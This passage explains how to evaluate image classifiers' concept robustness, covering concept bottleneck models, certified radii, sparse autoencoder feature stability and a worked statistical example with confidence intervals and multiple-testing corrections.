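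- The concept flip rate is the average number of concepts that change inside the generator.
- The prediction flip rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes.
- Decision function sensitivity is the average distance between the CBM's concept-score vectors for the original and the altered picture.

Both classifiers used the same ResNet-50 network, and the researchers kept only images on which the two originally agreed. They drew five random subsets of 200 images and tested both classifiers on each. They could therefore compare the classifiers within each subset, so that a subset of unusually difficult images would not favour either one.

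The table gives the prediction flip rates on CUB. Testing nine settings makes a chance finding more likely, so the researchers also applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction. It multiplies the smallest of the nine p-values by nine, the next by eight, and so on, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match.

| Alteration | Standard classifier | CBM | p-value | Corrected p-value |
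|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0.017 | 0.098 |
| Latent noise 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% | 0.012 | 0.086 |
| Latent noise 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0.021 | 0.098 |
| Latent noise 0.5 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 0.016 | 0.098 |
| Latent noise 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 0.022 | 0.098 |
| 1 concept switched | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0.025 | 0.098 |
| 2 concepts switched | 58.4% | 60.9% | 0.009 | 0.073 |
| 5 concepts switched | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.004 | 0.032 |
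| 10 concepts switched | 90.0% | 90.4% | 0.018 | 0.098 |

The CBM changed its prediction more often in every setting, but only the difference for five switched concepts, about two percentage points, is still significant at the 0.05 level after correction. The consistent direction suggests that the CBM has a small disadvantage, but it's weaker evidence than nine separate experiments would be, because the subsets came from one pool of images and could overlap. Repeating the test with newly trained classifiers would show whether the disadvantage comes from the design or is specific to this pair.

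RIVAL-10 has 18 concepts and ten easily distinguished classes. The strongest latent noise switched 8.4 of the 18 concepts on average but changed the predicted class of only about 0.02% of images for either classifier. The classes are so distinct that many concepts can change without changing the predicted class.

The results changed again when the researchers added ten classes similar to the original ones. Under latent noise, the CBM was often more stable than the standard classifier with a ResNet-50, but less stable at every noise level with a DenseNet-161, another standard network. At a noise level of 0.5, for example, the DenseNet CBM changed its prediction for 12.2% of images, compared with 9.1% for the standard classifier. Zhang and colleagues recommend concept bottlenecks particularly for tasks with similar classes, but the DenseNet results don't support that advice.

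They also attacked both classifiers through the generator. The CBM resisted attacks on the latent vector better than the standard classifier but was more vulnerable to attacks on the concepts. This fits their explanation that a bottleneck can filter out some variation but also give an attacker a new target.

### Which measure of concept change follows the class

Zhang and colleagues found that changes in the predicted class correlated more strongly with decision function sensitivity than with the number of switched concepts. Across the nine CUB settings, the CBM's prediction flip rate has a rank correlation of 0.98 with sensitivity and 0.90 with the number of switched concepts.

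Part of this advantage comes from taking the two measurements in different places. Sensitivity uses the CBM's own scores, which its class predictor receives directly, while the flip count comes from the generator. A fairer comparison would count flips in the CBM's scores. Distance would probably still do better because it includes shifts that don't cross a threshold, but it doesn't account for the weights either. In the example at the start, photograph 1 moved by 0.85 and kept its class, while photograph 2 moved by 0.03 and changed class. The change in the margin is a third measure worth reporting alongside distance, because it would predict the class exactly in a linear model.

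The generator also limits what these results show about errors. If five of 15 concepts change, the new picture may show a different species, and a changed prediction could then be correct. The reference label was the classifiers' shared prediction on the original picture, so the test can't distinguish a correct change from a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may also not carry over to photographs, CBMs trained end to end, or attacks on pixels. Sinha and colleagues attacked pixels, so the generator study doesn't repeat their test. It does show that the answer can depend on what the evaluator alters and measures, which makes its explanation of the older disagreement plausible but unproven.

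### A claimed 9,000-fold gain in robustness

A model can perform well on average under random noise and still make an error after a small, carefully chosen change. Worst-case tests therefore search for the smallest change that would flip the class. In a linear class predictor, the size of that change is the distance to the boundary calculated above, taken for the nearest rival class.

Aditya Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, used this distance both as a measure and as a training target. His defence, SPECTRA, adds a loss term that pushes training images further from the boundaries in concept space. He tested it on 15 CUB species with 312 concepts. According to the abstract, SPECTRA raised the shift needed for a successful attack from 0.46 to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the original, but the results in the paper do not match this.

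| Strength of the added term | Accuracy | Reported shift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 (recommended) | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,250 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36.8 million |

The claim combines results from two models. The model with a shift of 4,250 lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy, while the model that stayed within about two points had a shift of 14.30. Accuracy also rose by five points when the added term was very weak, so differences of a few points may only reflect variation between training runs.

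The size of the shift is a bigger problem. All 312 scores lie between 0 and 1, so two score vectors can be at most $\sqrt{312}$, or about 17.7, apart. If the nearest boundary were 4,250 away from one image's scores, no scores could reach it, and the model would have to predict the same class for every image. With 15 species, it would be right about 7% of the time, not 61.6%.

The paper calls its figure a "relative" norm without defining the term, but one possible explanation lies in its formula. The formula asks how far the scores must move for the rival class to win by a fixed amount $\epsilon$, which gives

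$$\frac{m+\epsilon}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

Photograph 1 from the first example has $m = 2.1$ and $\lVert d\rVert = 4.12$, so with $\epsilon = 0.01$ the formula gives a required shift of 0.51. Dividing all the model's weights by 10,000 changes neither the predictions nor the true distance to the boundary. The formula, however, now gives $0.01021/0.000412$, or about 25, although two sets of three scores between 0 and 1 can be at most 1.73 apart. Training that rewards large values of this formula could therefore succeed partly by shrinking the weights. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero, or checking whether the attacks still work on images, would show how much of the gain is real.

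For robustness, a larger distance in concept space must also require a larger pixel change. If a change to the image moves the concept scores by at most $L$ times the length of that change, then an attack that needs a concept shift of 0.46 needs a pixel change of at least $0.46/L$. The paper claims that an attack requiring a larger concept shift always needs a larger pixel change. This doesn't follow, because $0.46/L$ is only a minimum, and the pixel change needed could be much larger for one attack than for another. Training could also increase $L$ and undo some of the benefit.

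Even a real increase in an image's distance from the class boundaries would protect the predicted class but not the explanation, because the image's concepts could then change more before the prediction does. An evaluation of SPECTRA or a similar defence should therefore repeat the tests of Sinha and colleagues, which keep the class fixed and measure how much the concepts change.

### What a certificate guarantees

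A test can only show that the attacks someone tried didn't work. A certificate guarantees that no change up to a certain size, called the radius, will alter the result. Randomized smoothing, the most common method, adds random noise to the input many times and predicts the class that wins the most votes. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the share of votes for the winning class and $p_B$ the share for the runner-up. The smoothed prediction can't change within the radius

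$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For $\sigma = 0.10$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$,

$$R = 0.05\,(1.282+1.282) \approx 0.128.$$

If the vote had been 0.6 to 0.4, the radius would have been only 0.025. In practice, the evaluator estimates cautious bounds on the vote shares from a limited number of noisy samples, so the certificate comes with a confidence level such as 95%. The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the original classifier.

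The radius is a distance in the space where the noise is added. Zhang and colleagues added the noise to the generator's latent vector, so a radius of 0.128 in their study would be a distance between latent vectors, not images. With $\sigma = 0.10$ on CUB, the average radius was 0.103 for the standard classifier and 0.092 for the CBM. On RIVAL-10, both reached 0.246, which is close to the maximum that can be certified with 1,000 samples, so we can't tell from this result which model is more robust.

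They also certified predictions against switched concepts, using random switches as the noise. The radius is the number of concepts that can change without changing the class. With a 10% chance of switching each concept, the average radius on CUB was 0.002 for the standard classifier and 0.001 for the CBM. For nearly every image, the method couldn't guarantee that the class would stay the same if even one concept were switched.

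These certificates cover only the class. Hu and colleagues defined a joint guarantee for their Stable Vision Concept Transformer, a medical image classifier that adds noise to its input and removes it again with a diffusion model before computing the concepts. For every altered input $X'$ within distance $R$ of the original input $X$, the definition requires

$$V_k(g(X'),g(X)) \ge \beta \qquad\text{and}\qquad D(\bar{y}(X),\bar{y}(X')) \le \gamma.$$

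The first condition concerns the explanation and, with $k = 10$ and $\beta = 0.8$, requires at least eight of the ten highest-scoring concepts to stay in the top ten. The second limits how far the class probabilities can move, measured by the Rényi divergence $D$, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Together they restrict the model to the cell of the four-way table where both the class and the concepts are kept, although the second condition guarantees the same class only if $\gamma$ is small enough.

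How small depends on the two most probable classes. The Rényi divergence has an adjustable order, and for order 2 with only two classes the limit is

$$\gamma \le -\ln(4p_1p_2).$$

The largest possible $\gamma$ is 1.02 if the classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.041 if they have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The second condition requires $\sigma \ge R/\sqrt{\gamma}$, so noise of $\sigma = 0.10$ certifies a radius of 0.101 in the first case and 0.020 in the second. These radii are a little smaller than the 0.128 and 0.025 from the earlier formula.

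The first condition requires its own amount of noise, which depends on the gaps between the concept scores around rank $k$. If those scores are tied and all the scores sum to 1, the formula gives an infinite noise level, so it can't certify any radius, whatever the class probabilities are. The same problem makes top-$k$ overlap unreliable for concepts with nearly equal scores.

Both conditions are necessary because the class predictor in this model receives the image features as well as the concept scores, which are weighted sums of those features. A linear class predictor could therefore make exactly the same predictions from the image features alone, and stable concepts would be weak evidence that the predicted class is stable.

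The method reduced the relative change in concept scores under attack much more on skin lesions than on lung CT scans. With pixel changes of at most 8/255, the relative change on skin lesions was 0.16, compared with 0.37 for a label-free CBM. On lung CT scans, it was 0.64, compared with 0.67. Hu and colleagues reported these distances and cosine similarities, but not the top-$k$ overlap that their definition guarantees. The results show an improvement under the attacks they tried, but not how large a certified radius is achievable for a useful $\beta$.

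The joint guarantee applies to changes in the transformer's token embeddings, the vectors that the network computes from the image patches. To extend the guarantee to pixels, the evaluator would need to know how much this computation can enlarge a change. If it enlarges changes by at most a factor of 5, a radius of 0.10 for the embeddings guarantees the same result for pixel changes up to 0.02.

Neither guarantee is likely to hold when a body part is hidden. The beak mask from the earlier example covers 720 pixels with three colour values each. If covering the beak changes each value by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the total change has a length of $\sqrt{2160\times 0.3^2}$, or about 14. That is more than 100 times a radius of 0.128, even if the radius applied to pixels. The generator may have no latent vector that produces the same bird with a grey patch on its beak.

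A larger radius would not solve the problem, because the guarantee applies even when the evidence for a concept is hidden. Suppose three of a photograph's top ten concepts describe the beak. When a patch covers the beak, a model that reports only what is visible should drop all three. That would leave seven of the original ten, so the model would violate the guarantee even though its answer was correct.

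## Evaluating features that have no concept labels

The tests described so far need a list of named concepts, and most image models don't have one. A vision transformer's vector for each patch has several hundred numbers, and a single number rarely stands for one property. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites this vector as a few active features from a dictionary of thousands. Nobody chooses the features in advance, so the evaluator must work out what each feature means and whether it is stable.

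### From patch activations to named features

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained SAEs on patch activations from CLIP and from DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without text. For a patch with activation vector $x$, the encoder computes the strength of every feature:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

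ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and a feature is active if its value is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active features:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in activation space. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1$, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second encourages the use of few features. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations.

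In a small example, an activation has two numbers and a dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, with $b_{\text{dec}}=0$ and $b_{\text{enc}}=-0.5$ for every feature. For the activation $x=(2, 0.3)$, the values before ReLU are 1.5, −0.2 and −1.46. Only the feature with direction (1, 0) is active, and the decoder returns $\hat{x}=(1.5, 0)$. The dictionaries that Stevens and colleagues used had 24,576 features.

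To name a feature, a person looks at the images that activate it most and decides what they have in common. The name therefore depends on which images the person sees. Stevens and colleagues found a DINOv2 feature that responded to pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. Even a good set of top images shows only the feature's strongest responses and gives little information about weak ones, which may be common on damaged photographs.

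To build a concept activation vector, the evaluator instead starts with a named concept, such as stripes. The evaluator collects images that show the concept and images that don't, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer of the network. The classifier's weights are the vector. Its dot product with a new image's activations gives a concept score, and its dot product with the gradient of a class score estimates how much the concept contributes to that class. Because the vector has a name and labelled examples, the earlier tests of stability and grounding apply to its scores unchanged.

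### Comparing features on clean and altered images

Testing whether SAE features survive an alteration takes five steps.

1. Train the SAE on clean images, then freeze it, along with any averages used to normalise the activations.
2. Run the clean photograph and its altered copy through the transformer and record the activations at the same layer.
3. Encode every patch and compare the active features at each position, using Jaccard similarity or top-$k$ overlap.
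4. Average the results over masked patches and visible patches separately.
5. Report the reconstruction error for the same two groups.

Comparing activations position by position only makes sense if the alteration leaves the image content in place, so it suits noise and masks better than elastic distortion. If the evaluator masks patches by dropping their tokens instead of covering their pixels, those patches have no activations, and the evaluator can compare only the visible ones.

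The invented Jaccard similarities below show why the two groups need separate averages. The mask covers a beak and touches 6 of 196 patches.

| Patches | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|
| 6 masked | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 190 visible | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| All 196 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The overall averages are almost equal, but model S kept most of its features at positions where a grey patch now covers the image. Those features must have come from the rest of the photograph. The visible patches have the same pixels as before, so any change in their features comes from information exchanged between patches. This test also needs a control mask.

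Some studies give each feature one value per image, its highest activation across all patches. Like whole-image concept scores, this value does not show whether the feature's location has changed.

Reconstruction error shows whether the dictionary still describes the activations. A convenient form is

$$E = \frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

In the two-number example, $E$ is 0.34/4.09, or about 8%. Suppose blur changes the activation to (2, −1.5). The values before ReLU are now 1.5, −2.0 and −2.9, so the same feature is active at the same strength, and every stability metric gives a perfect score. But $E$ rises to 2.5/6.25, or 40%, because the activation changed a lot in a direction that the active feature does not represent.

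An SAE that works well on ordinary photographs can miss information that the network's embeddings still contain about unusual images. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the summary token that a network computes for each ImageNet photograph, then trained linear classifiers on either the SAE features or the original embeddings. For DINOv2, the features raised accuracy on pencil sketches from 62.2% to 63.4%, but lowered it on paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions from 75.2% to 66.3%. Across three networks and four shifted image sets, the features beat the embeddings in only five of twelve comparisons, although Olson and colleagues conclude that SAE features improve generalisation to unfamiliar images.

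### Why two training runs give different dictionaries

A frozen SAE always gives the same features for the same image, but retraining it with a different random seed can change the dictionary. Stability across training runs is therefore a separate question from stability under blur or occlusion.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) traces the problem to the size of the dictionary. When the dictionary has more features than the activation has dimensions, several combinations of features can rebuild the same activation. For example, (1, 1) is the sum of the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and also 1.41 times the direction (0.71, 0.71). The paper proves that even two SAEs with identical dictionaries can activate different features for the same input and rebuild it equally well.

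They propose three changes to the TopK SAE. Letting features take negative values removes the need for separate features with opposite directions. A training penalty pushes features that are active together, or nearly so, towards being perpendicular, which makes it harder for one combination to imitate another. For a dictionary $D$ and feature values $z$, it aims for

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2,$$

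with $\delta$ as small as possible. Finally, an encoder that refines its answer over five steps replaces the single-step one, which may be too simple to find the best combination.

To measure stability, Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs with different seeds, matched their features by direction and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the active sets. The table gives their results for DINOv2 patches, with 4,096 features and 40 active at a time. The last column converts the Jaccard similarity into an approximate number of shared features.

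| SAE | Reconstruction error | Jaccard between runs | Shared features, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.217 | 0.519 | 27 |
| With negative values | 0.235 | 0.524 | 28 |
| With the penalty added | 0.237 | 0.585 | 30 |
| With the five-step encoder added | 0.191 | 0.356 | 21 |

On synthetic data with a known dictionary, all three changes together raised the similarity from 0.11 to 0.997. On real activations the gain is modest, and no version improves both stability and reconstruction accuracy. The version with the penalty is more stable than TopK but reconstructs the activations less accurately, while the five-step encoder is more accurate but less stable. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution for the five-step encoder.

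About a third of a patch's active TopK features therefore depend on the dictionary's training seed. Before claiming that "striped wing" survives fog, the evaluator should repeat the whole test with dictionaries trained from several seeds and report how much the results vary.

Concept activation vectors also vary between training runs. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) trained each vector 15 times in six convolutional networks. They define a concept's stability as the average cosine similarity between its vectors multiplied by their average F1 score, which measures how well the vectors separate the concept from others. In the shallowest layer they tested of the object detector YOLOv5, stability was 0.73 for vectors with one weight per channel and 0.20 for vectors with a separate weight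 for every channel and position. The second kind probably scored lower because it has many more weights to learn from just 80 examples.

### Features that appear when an image loses its structure

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) found in *From Noise to Narrative* that a CLIP transformer activated more features as images became less recognisable. They trained an SAE with 49,152 features for each layer, using ordinary photographs, then cut test photographs into squares and shuffled the squares. The table gives the average number of active features in five of the twelve layers.

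| Layer | Intact | 112-pixel squares | 56-pixel squares | 28-pixel squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,007.9 | 1,007.9 | 1,007.9 | 1,007.9 |
| 5 | 965.2 | 966.9 | 969.0 | 973.1 |
| 6 | 966.4 | 974.2 | 987.5 | 1,004.3 |
| 8 | 984.2 | 984.3 | 984.8 | 988.7 |
| 12 | 829.1 | 829.2 | 829.4 | 829.6 |

The increase is largest in layer 6, where the smallest squares add 38 features. This is only about 4%, though Suresh and colleagues call the increase steep. The increase was much larger in a language model, where shuffling single words raised the count in layer 9 from 68 to 149. The image SAEs are also not very sparse. If the counts are per patch, as is usual, the layer 6 SAE uses 966 features to describe 768 numbers, so it would be hard to justify treating each feature as a concept.

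The shuffling may also have added features by creating new edges inside the model's patches. This transformer divides a 224-pixel image into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and none of the three square sizes lines up with them. The boundaries between 112-pixel squares cut through 13 patches, those between 56-pixel squares through 33, and those between 28-pixel squares through all 49. The number of features added in layer 6 (8, 21 and 38) rises in nearly the same proportion, so some of these features could represent the new edges. Shuffling 32-pixel squares would leave every patch intact and distinguish the two explanations.

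In another experiment, Suresh and colleagues gave the transformer 1.3 million images of random noise and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. They then searched 50,000 real photographs for the ones that activated each feature most. Many features had a clear theme, such as bookshelves in layer 9 or elephants in layer 12. For some of these features, adding the feature's direction to the activations of 32 unrelated photographs made CLIP give all of them the feature's label.

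They also trained a second set of noise SAEs and measured how many features the two sets shared. The overlap was 35% in the first three layers, 14% in layers 5 and 6, and 25% in deeper layers. They call this pattern and the rise in active features "conceptual wandering", meaning that, given noise or a scrambled image, the middle layers activate a wide range of meaningful features that the input does not support.

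The low overlap is weak evidence for wandering, because SAEs trained on ordinary photographs also learn different features from run to run. Suresh and colleagues also changed training settings, such as the learning rate, from layer to layer, which could affect the overlap. A feature that fires on both noise and elephants doesn't show that the transformer detected an elephant in the noise, because the feature may respond to a texture that the two share.

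Suresh and colleagues did not test blur or occlusion, but their results give evaluators a reason to look for added features as well as lost ones. When a patch covers a beak, new features at that position could come from the grey fill, the surrounding plumage or a general disturbance of the network. Control masks and the same fill on a blank image would help tell these apart, since a feature that appears under every grey patch represents the patch, regardless of the feature's name.

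### How far to trust a feature's name

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, checked SAE features against the labels in CUB and COCO. For each labelled concept, they searched for a set of up to three features that together were active on the right images, and counted the concept as detected if any feature in the set was active. This suits a concept that the SAE has split into cases, such as thin and broad stripes. It works less well if one feature represents stripes and another the belly, because either alone would count as "striped belly".

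A good match can still come from a correlated cue, so they also changed the evidence. An image editor altered one attribute of a bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, or removed one type of object from a COCO scene. They then calculated

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change in the share of images on which the matched features are active. Suppose the edit raises detection of "spotted breast" from 10% to 60% and lowers detection of "solid breast" from 70% to 40%. The score is then 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. The maximum is 2 for the birds but 1 for the COCO scenes, where nothing is added.

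Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on this test, whereas a popular measure of whether a feature responds to similar images barely distinguished them from trained ones. Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. On CUB, for example, the TopK SAE's matches kept improving up to 2,048 features, while its TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. A feature whose name fits the clean photographs well may therefore respond unreliably to the edits. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes.

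Every SAE also matched the labels much less closely than linear classifiers trained on the same embeddings, so the network holds concept information that no small group of SAE features captures. If a "striped" feature disappears under blur, the network may still represent the stripes. A concept activation vector for stripes can help check this.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested descriptions of features without using concept labels. They gave a language model captions of image patches and the feature's activation on each patch. The model inferred what the feature responds to, then used that description to predict the feature's activations on other images. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of SAE, network and dataset, although every SAE explained at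 least 89% of the variance in the activations. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate description. The captions may have left out what a feature responds to, so a low correlation doesn't prove that the feature has no clear meaning. In a survey, the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's, but the survey covered only two features and 14 usable images, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

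An SAE can also break up a concept within a single photograph, because it encodes each patch separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) compares DINOv2 features with annotated regions in photographs of scenes. The features from its modified SAE matched these regions more closely in spatial pattern, but reconstruction was somewhat worse. In a patch-by-patch stability test, a fragmented feature could appear unstable even when the concept as a whole is stable, so it helps to compare whole regions too.

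None of these studies compares an unlabelled feature on a clean photograph with the same feature on a blurred, foggy or partly covered copy. Klotz and colleagues come closest, but their edits produce clean images, and they use one embedding for the whole image. Mikriukov and colleagues added faint noise to images, but only to smooth the gradients that estimate a concept's contribution to a prediction. They report that these gradients are less stable in shallow layers, which doesn't show whether the concept is still detected. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a stability test with adversarial changes, but the tested features are trained on concept labels and masks.

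A name that fits a feature on clean images may not fit it on damaged ones, so an evaluator has to test the name on damaged images directly. Suppose a feature called "striped" is active on 100 patches of clean photographs, and 90 of them show stripes. After the evaluator adds noise, the feature is active on 150 patches, but people can see stripes in only 75, so the name's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 50%. If the noisy patches that activate the feature most are plain feathers covered in speckles, "fine texture" would be a more accurate name on both sets of images.

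## A complete evaluation, worked through with numbers

The two bird classifiers in this section and all their results are invented. Both classifiers are CBMs with 20 concepts and a linear class predictor. They each identify 75% of the clean test photographs correctly, but respond differently to noise and masks.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accuracy kept under noise | 92% | 84% |
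| Jaccard similarity under noise | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Target-random contrast | 0.02 | 0.45 |

Model A is the better choice if judged only on accuracy and Jaccard similarity, but its concept scores hardly depend on the body parts the concepts describe. Which model is better therefore depends on what it will be used for.

### The order of work

1. **Write down the claim.** Here it is that a birdwatcher can use the listed concepts to check a prediction, even in a noisy photograph. The evaluator requires the model to keep at least 80% of its accuracy, a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.60 and a contrast of at least 0.20. These limits are judgement calls, so the evaluator sets them before seeing any results.
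2. **Choose photographs with visible concepts.** The evaluator starts with 500 photographs, ten from each of 50 species. In each one, an annotator was certain of at least four concepts whose body parts are in view.
3. **Fix the thresholds.** On separate clean photographs, the evaluator sets each model's threshold so that six concepts are active on average. The evaluator then removes 100 test photographs in which either model fails to detect four of the visible concepts. This leaves 400, eight per species.
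4. **Run the distortions and masks.** The results below are for noise at a level where a panel of people could still recognise all 20 concepts. Blur, fog and compression get separate results. For the masks, the evaluator tests four concepts per photograph, covering the concept's own part, random regions of the same area and an unrelated body part. Each concept appears in 80 of these tests, which makes 1,600 image-concept pairs.
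5. **Compute the measures.** Prediction robustness, concept stability and grounding each get their own figures, with no combined score.
6. **Inspect failures by eye.** The evaluator looks at the worst cases and at a random sample.

The first step is easy to skip with bird photographs. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found that 72 of the 123 papers they reviewed used CUB. They list CUB among the datasets without a well-defined use case, because correcting its concepts has no clear practical consequence.

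### Why model A looks better

The mask results explain most of the difference between the models.

| Average concept score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Own part masked | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Random region masked | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Unrelated body part masked | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Model A's scores barely fall when the named part is covered, so it probably infers its concepts from the species, the shortcut described earlier. That would make the concepts stable under noise but ungrounded. Model B relies on small regions, where noise can do more damage.

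Model B's lower stability is still a fault. People could recognise the concepts in the noisy photographs, but Model B kept only 75% of its original concepts on average, or about four and a half out of six, while Model A kept 91%.

Model A suits a wildlife camera that only counts species, because it correctly identifies 69% of the noisy photographs, compared with 63% for model B. Model B suits the birdwatcher, because it meets all three limits and model A fails the one for grounding. Model B is no less accurate than model A on clean photographs. On noisy ones, the birdwatcher can expect one or two of the six listed concepts to be wrong or missing.

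To test this explanation, the evaluator finds individual photographs of 30 birds that lack a concept typical of their species, such as brown females of a species with red males. Model A predicts the missing concept as present for 26 of them and model B for 7, which supports the idea that model A infers concepts from the species.

During the inspection, the evaluator also finds a mistake in the test. Model B's contrast for "yellow leg" is only 0.05, but in most photographs the mask covers one leg and leaves the other visible. When the evaluator masks both legs, the contrast rises to 0.38. With 20 concepts, this correction raises the overall contrast from 0.45 to 0.47. The evaluator reports both figures, because correcting only the results that look wrong would favour one model.

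### Pairing each photograph with its clean copy

Noise lowers model A's accuracy on the 400 photographs from 75% to 69%, or from 300 correct predictions to 276. It makes 30 correct predictions wrong and 6 wrong predictions correct. The evaluator gives each photograph in the first group a value of 1, each in the second group a value of −1, and all others 0. These 400 values have an average of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.294.

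Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for such comparisons. He wrote them for tests of language models, but they apply equally to photographs. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of photographs, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side:

$$0.06 \pm 1.96\times\frac{0.294}{\sqrt{400}} = 0.06 \pm 0.029.$$

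The fall is therefore between about 3 and 9 percentage points. If the evaluator treated the clean and noisy photographs as two unrelated samples, the interval would run from −0.2 to 12.2 points, and the fall would not be statistically significant. Pairing removes the variation between easy and difficult photographs because that variation affects both copies equally.

### Resampling photographs, not image-concept pairs

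Model B's contrast of 0.45 is an average over 1,600 image-concept pairs, but the pairs are not independent. If a bird is small or partly in shadow, all four of its concepts may have low contrast.

The evaluator should average the four contrasts in each photograph before computing the standard error. If these 400 averages have a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error is $0.30/\sqrt{400} = 0.015$, and the interval runs from 0.42 to 0.48. Treating the 1600 pairs as independent would make the interval too narrow. If the contrasts have a standard deviation of 0.40 across pairs, the standard error would be $0.40/\sqrt{1600} = 0.010$, and the interval would run from 0.43 to 0.47.

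The difference depends on how similar the results within a photograph are. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the standard formula for the design effect, which is the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

$$\mathrm{DE} = 1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Here $m$ is the number of results per group and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. With four concepts and a correlation of 0.42, the design effect is 2.26, so the standard error is 1.5 times as large. Miller found a larger effect in a reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage, where grouping made the standard error three times as large.

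The bootstrap gives a similar interval without a formula. The evaluator draws 400 photographs at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all four concept results from each one. The evaluator then recalculates the contrast, repeats the process 2,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results. *BioLoom* (2026) also keeps the labels of each biomedical image together. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) draws whole patients, because images of the same patient resemble one another.

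Photographs can be clustered by species, just as images can be clustered by patient. If the claim covers species outside the test, the evaluator should sample whole species. With eight photographs per species and a correlation of 0.1 between the average contrasts of photographs of the same species, the design effect is 1.7, which widens model B's interval to 0.41–0.49.

The same arithmetic helps choose the sample size. If a small pilot suggests a standard deviation of 0.30, an interval of ±0.03 requires $(1.96\times0.30/0.03)^2$, or about 384 photographs. The software library *evalci* (2026) does a related calculation for language models, estimating how many test items are needed to detect a given difference.

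### Averaging over concepts

Each concept here appears in 80 tests, so all 20 count equally. Without this balance, common concepts dominate the average, as in this example:

| Concept | Photographs | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Black eye | 300 | 0.60 |
| Curved beak | 80 | 0.50 |
| Striped tail | 20 | 0.10 |

Averaging over all 400 pairs gives 0.56, which mostly reflects the result for "black eye". Averaging the three concepts equally gives 0.40. The equal average is better for a claim about the whole list of concepts, but it is less precise because a third of it depends on only 20 photographs.

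André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, using 19 models on each of 12 segmentation and 12 classification tasks. Reliable confidence intervals needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the task and the measure. Averages that gave each class equal weight needed more cases than averages over all cases. An evaluator with 20 photographs of a striped tail should therefore report that concept's result as tentative, even if the overall interval is narrow.

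### Testing 20 concepts at once

Suppose the evaluator tests whether each of model A's 20 contrasts differs from zero. If none truly differed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level would be $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

Model A's three lowest p-values are 0.001, 0.020 and 0.040. The Holm-Bonferroni correction described earlier multiplies them by 20, 19 and 18, giving 0.02, 0.38 and 0.72. Only the first, for "red crown", remains significant, and even that concept's contrast of 0.06 is far below the limit of 0.20.

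### Repeating the test over training runs

An interval based on photographs applies only to the trained copy the evaluator tested. Retraining the same design with a different random seed can produce a model that relies on different evidence. André and colleagues treat this variation as a source of uncertainty separate from the choice of test images.

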